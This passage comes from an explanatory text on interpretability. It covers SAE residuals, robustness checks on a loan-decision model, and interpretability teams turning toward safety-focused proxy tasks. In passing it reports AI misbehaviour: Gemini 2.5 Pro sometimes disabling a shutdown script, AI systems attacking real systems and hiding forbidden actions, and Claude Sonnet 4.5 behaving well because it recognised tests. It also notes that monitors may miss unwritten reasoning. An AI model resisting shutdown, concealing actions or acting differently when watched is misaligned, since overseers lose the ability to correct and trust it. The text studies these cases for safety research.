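Many papers already report the rise in loss on ordinary text, and Bushnaq would convert this into lost training compute. Neither figure is specific to loan decisions, so the table reports how much swapping errors changes the margin. It includes the largest change because an average can hide a few applicants for whom the error decides the outcome.

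The figure for overturning the claim, 1.4, serves as a robustness value. A reader who doubts the claim can judge whether an untested application might plausibly exceed that figure, and here the margin is small.

The bootstrap figures show which parts of the diagram to trust, and the randomised networks show whether the method would find a circuit in any network. Recording later changes guards against the same abuse as adding arcs to a path diagram. Here, the job features that the researcher added late are also the unstable ones, which is a reason to leave them out of the main claim.

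These results are good evidence that income features raise the margin, but not that the model decides on income and debt alone, because swapping the error changed about 8% of decisions. Some of those changes may have come from combining two activations that don't normally occur together. Swapping in random errors of the same length would help check this.

Reporting the full list would take a lot of compute for a large model, because each randomised copy may need its own SAE. But stating the claim and the later changes takes no extra compute, and the swaps need only extra runs of the model.

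### Judging explanations by their use

Two leading interpretability teams have stopped treating complete explanation as their main aim. Google DeepMind's team explained why in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, December 2025). They had spent much of 2024 on SAEs, measuring progress by how well the reconstruction performed at a given number of active features. Looking back, they didn't know what to conclude from an error that was lower but still substantial, or how low it needed to be. They now prefer proxy tasks, which are tests with a clear result that stand in for a real safety goal, such as discovering a hidden goal that other researchers have trained into a model.

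They also advise trying the simplest method first. When Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script meant to shut it down, they read its written reasoning and found that it seemed confused about whether to finish its task or allow the shutdown. They changed the prompt to say that shutdown took priority, and the model then always complied, so they didn't need to examine the network's internals. Similarly, someone who only wants to know whether postcodes affect the loan model's decisions can change the postcode on some applications and compare the answers, without using an SAE or measuring a residual.

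Anthropic's team has moved in a similar direction. Its long-term aim had been to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable parts. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now concentrates more on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on new ways to describe a model's cognition at different levels of abstraction. One reason is that newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, so people who monitor only what a model writes may miss more. Another reason is that AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to know why.

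This is a strong argument against treating a lower FVU as an achievement in itself. But Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that proxy tasks can mislead too. A lie detector that recognises only explicit plans to lie could score very well on a test and miss strategic deception. *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a critique of their position, argues that researchers who pursue both understanding and better task scores end up prioritising the scores, and that the methods they keep are not necessarily the ones that produced understanding. Nanda and colleagues want part of the field to continue curiosity-driven research, though they disagree among themselves about how much.

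The residual also matters for some mechanistic claims that come from practical safety work. The main example in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* is a test of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. The model showed no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests, apparently because it recognised them as tests. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with this awareness from its activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%.

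The claim that awareness of the tests contributed to the perfect score can hold even if the residual is large, because the researchers changed the activations and saw the behaviour change. Subtracting random directions of the same length would help to rule out general disruption as the cause. Taking 8% as the model's true rate is riskier, because it assumes that no awareness remained elsewhere in the activations, and Nanda and colleagues describe the fix as partial. The true rate could be higher than 8% if some awareness remained, or lower if the subtraction itself caused some of the bad behaviour.
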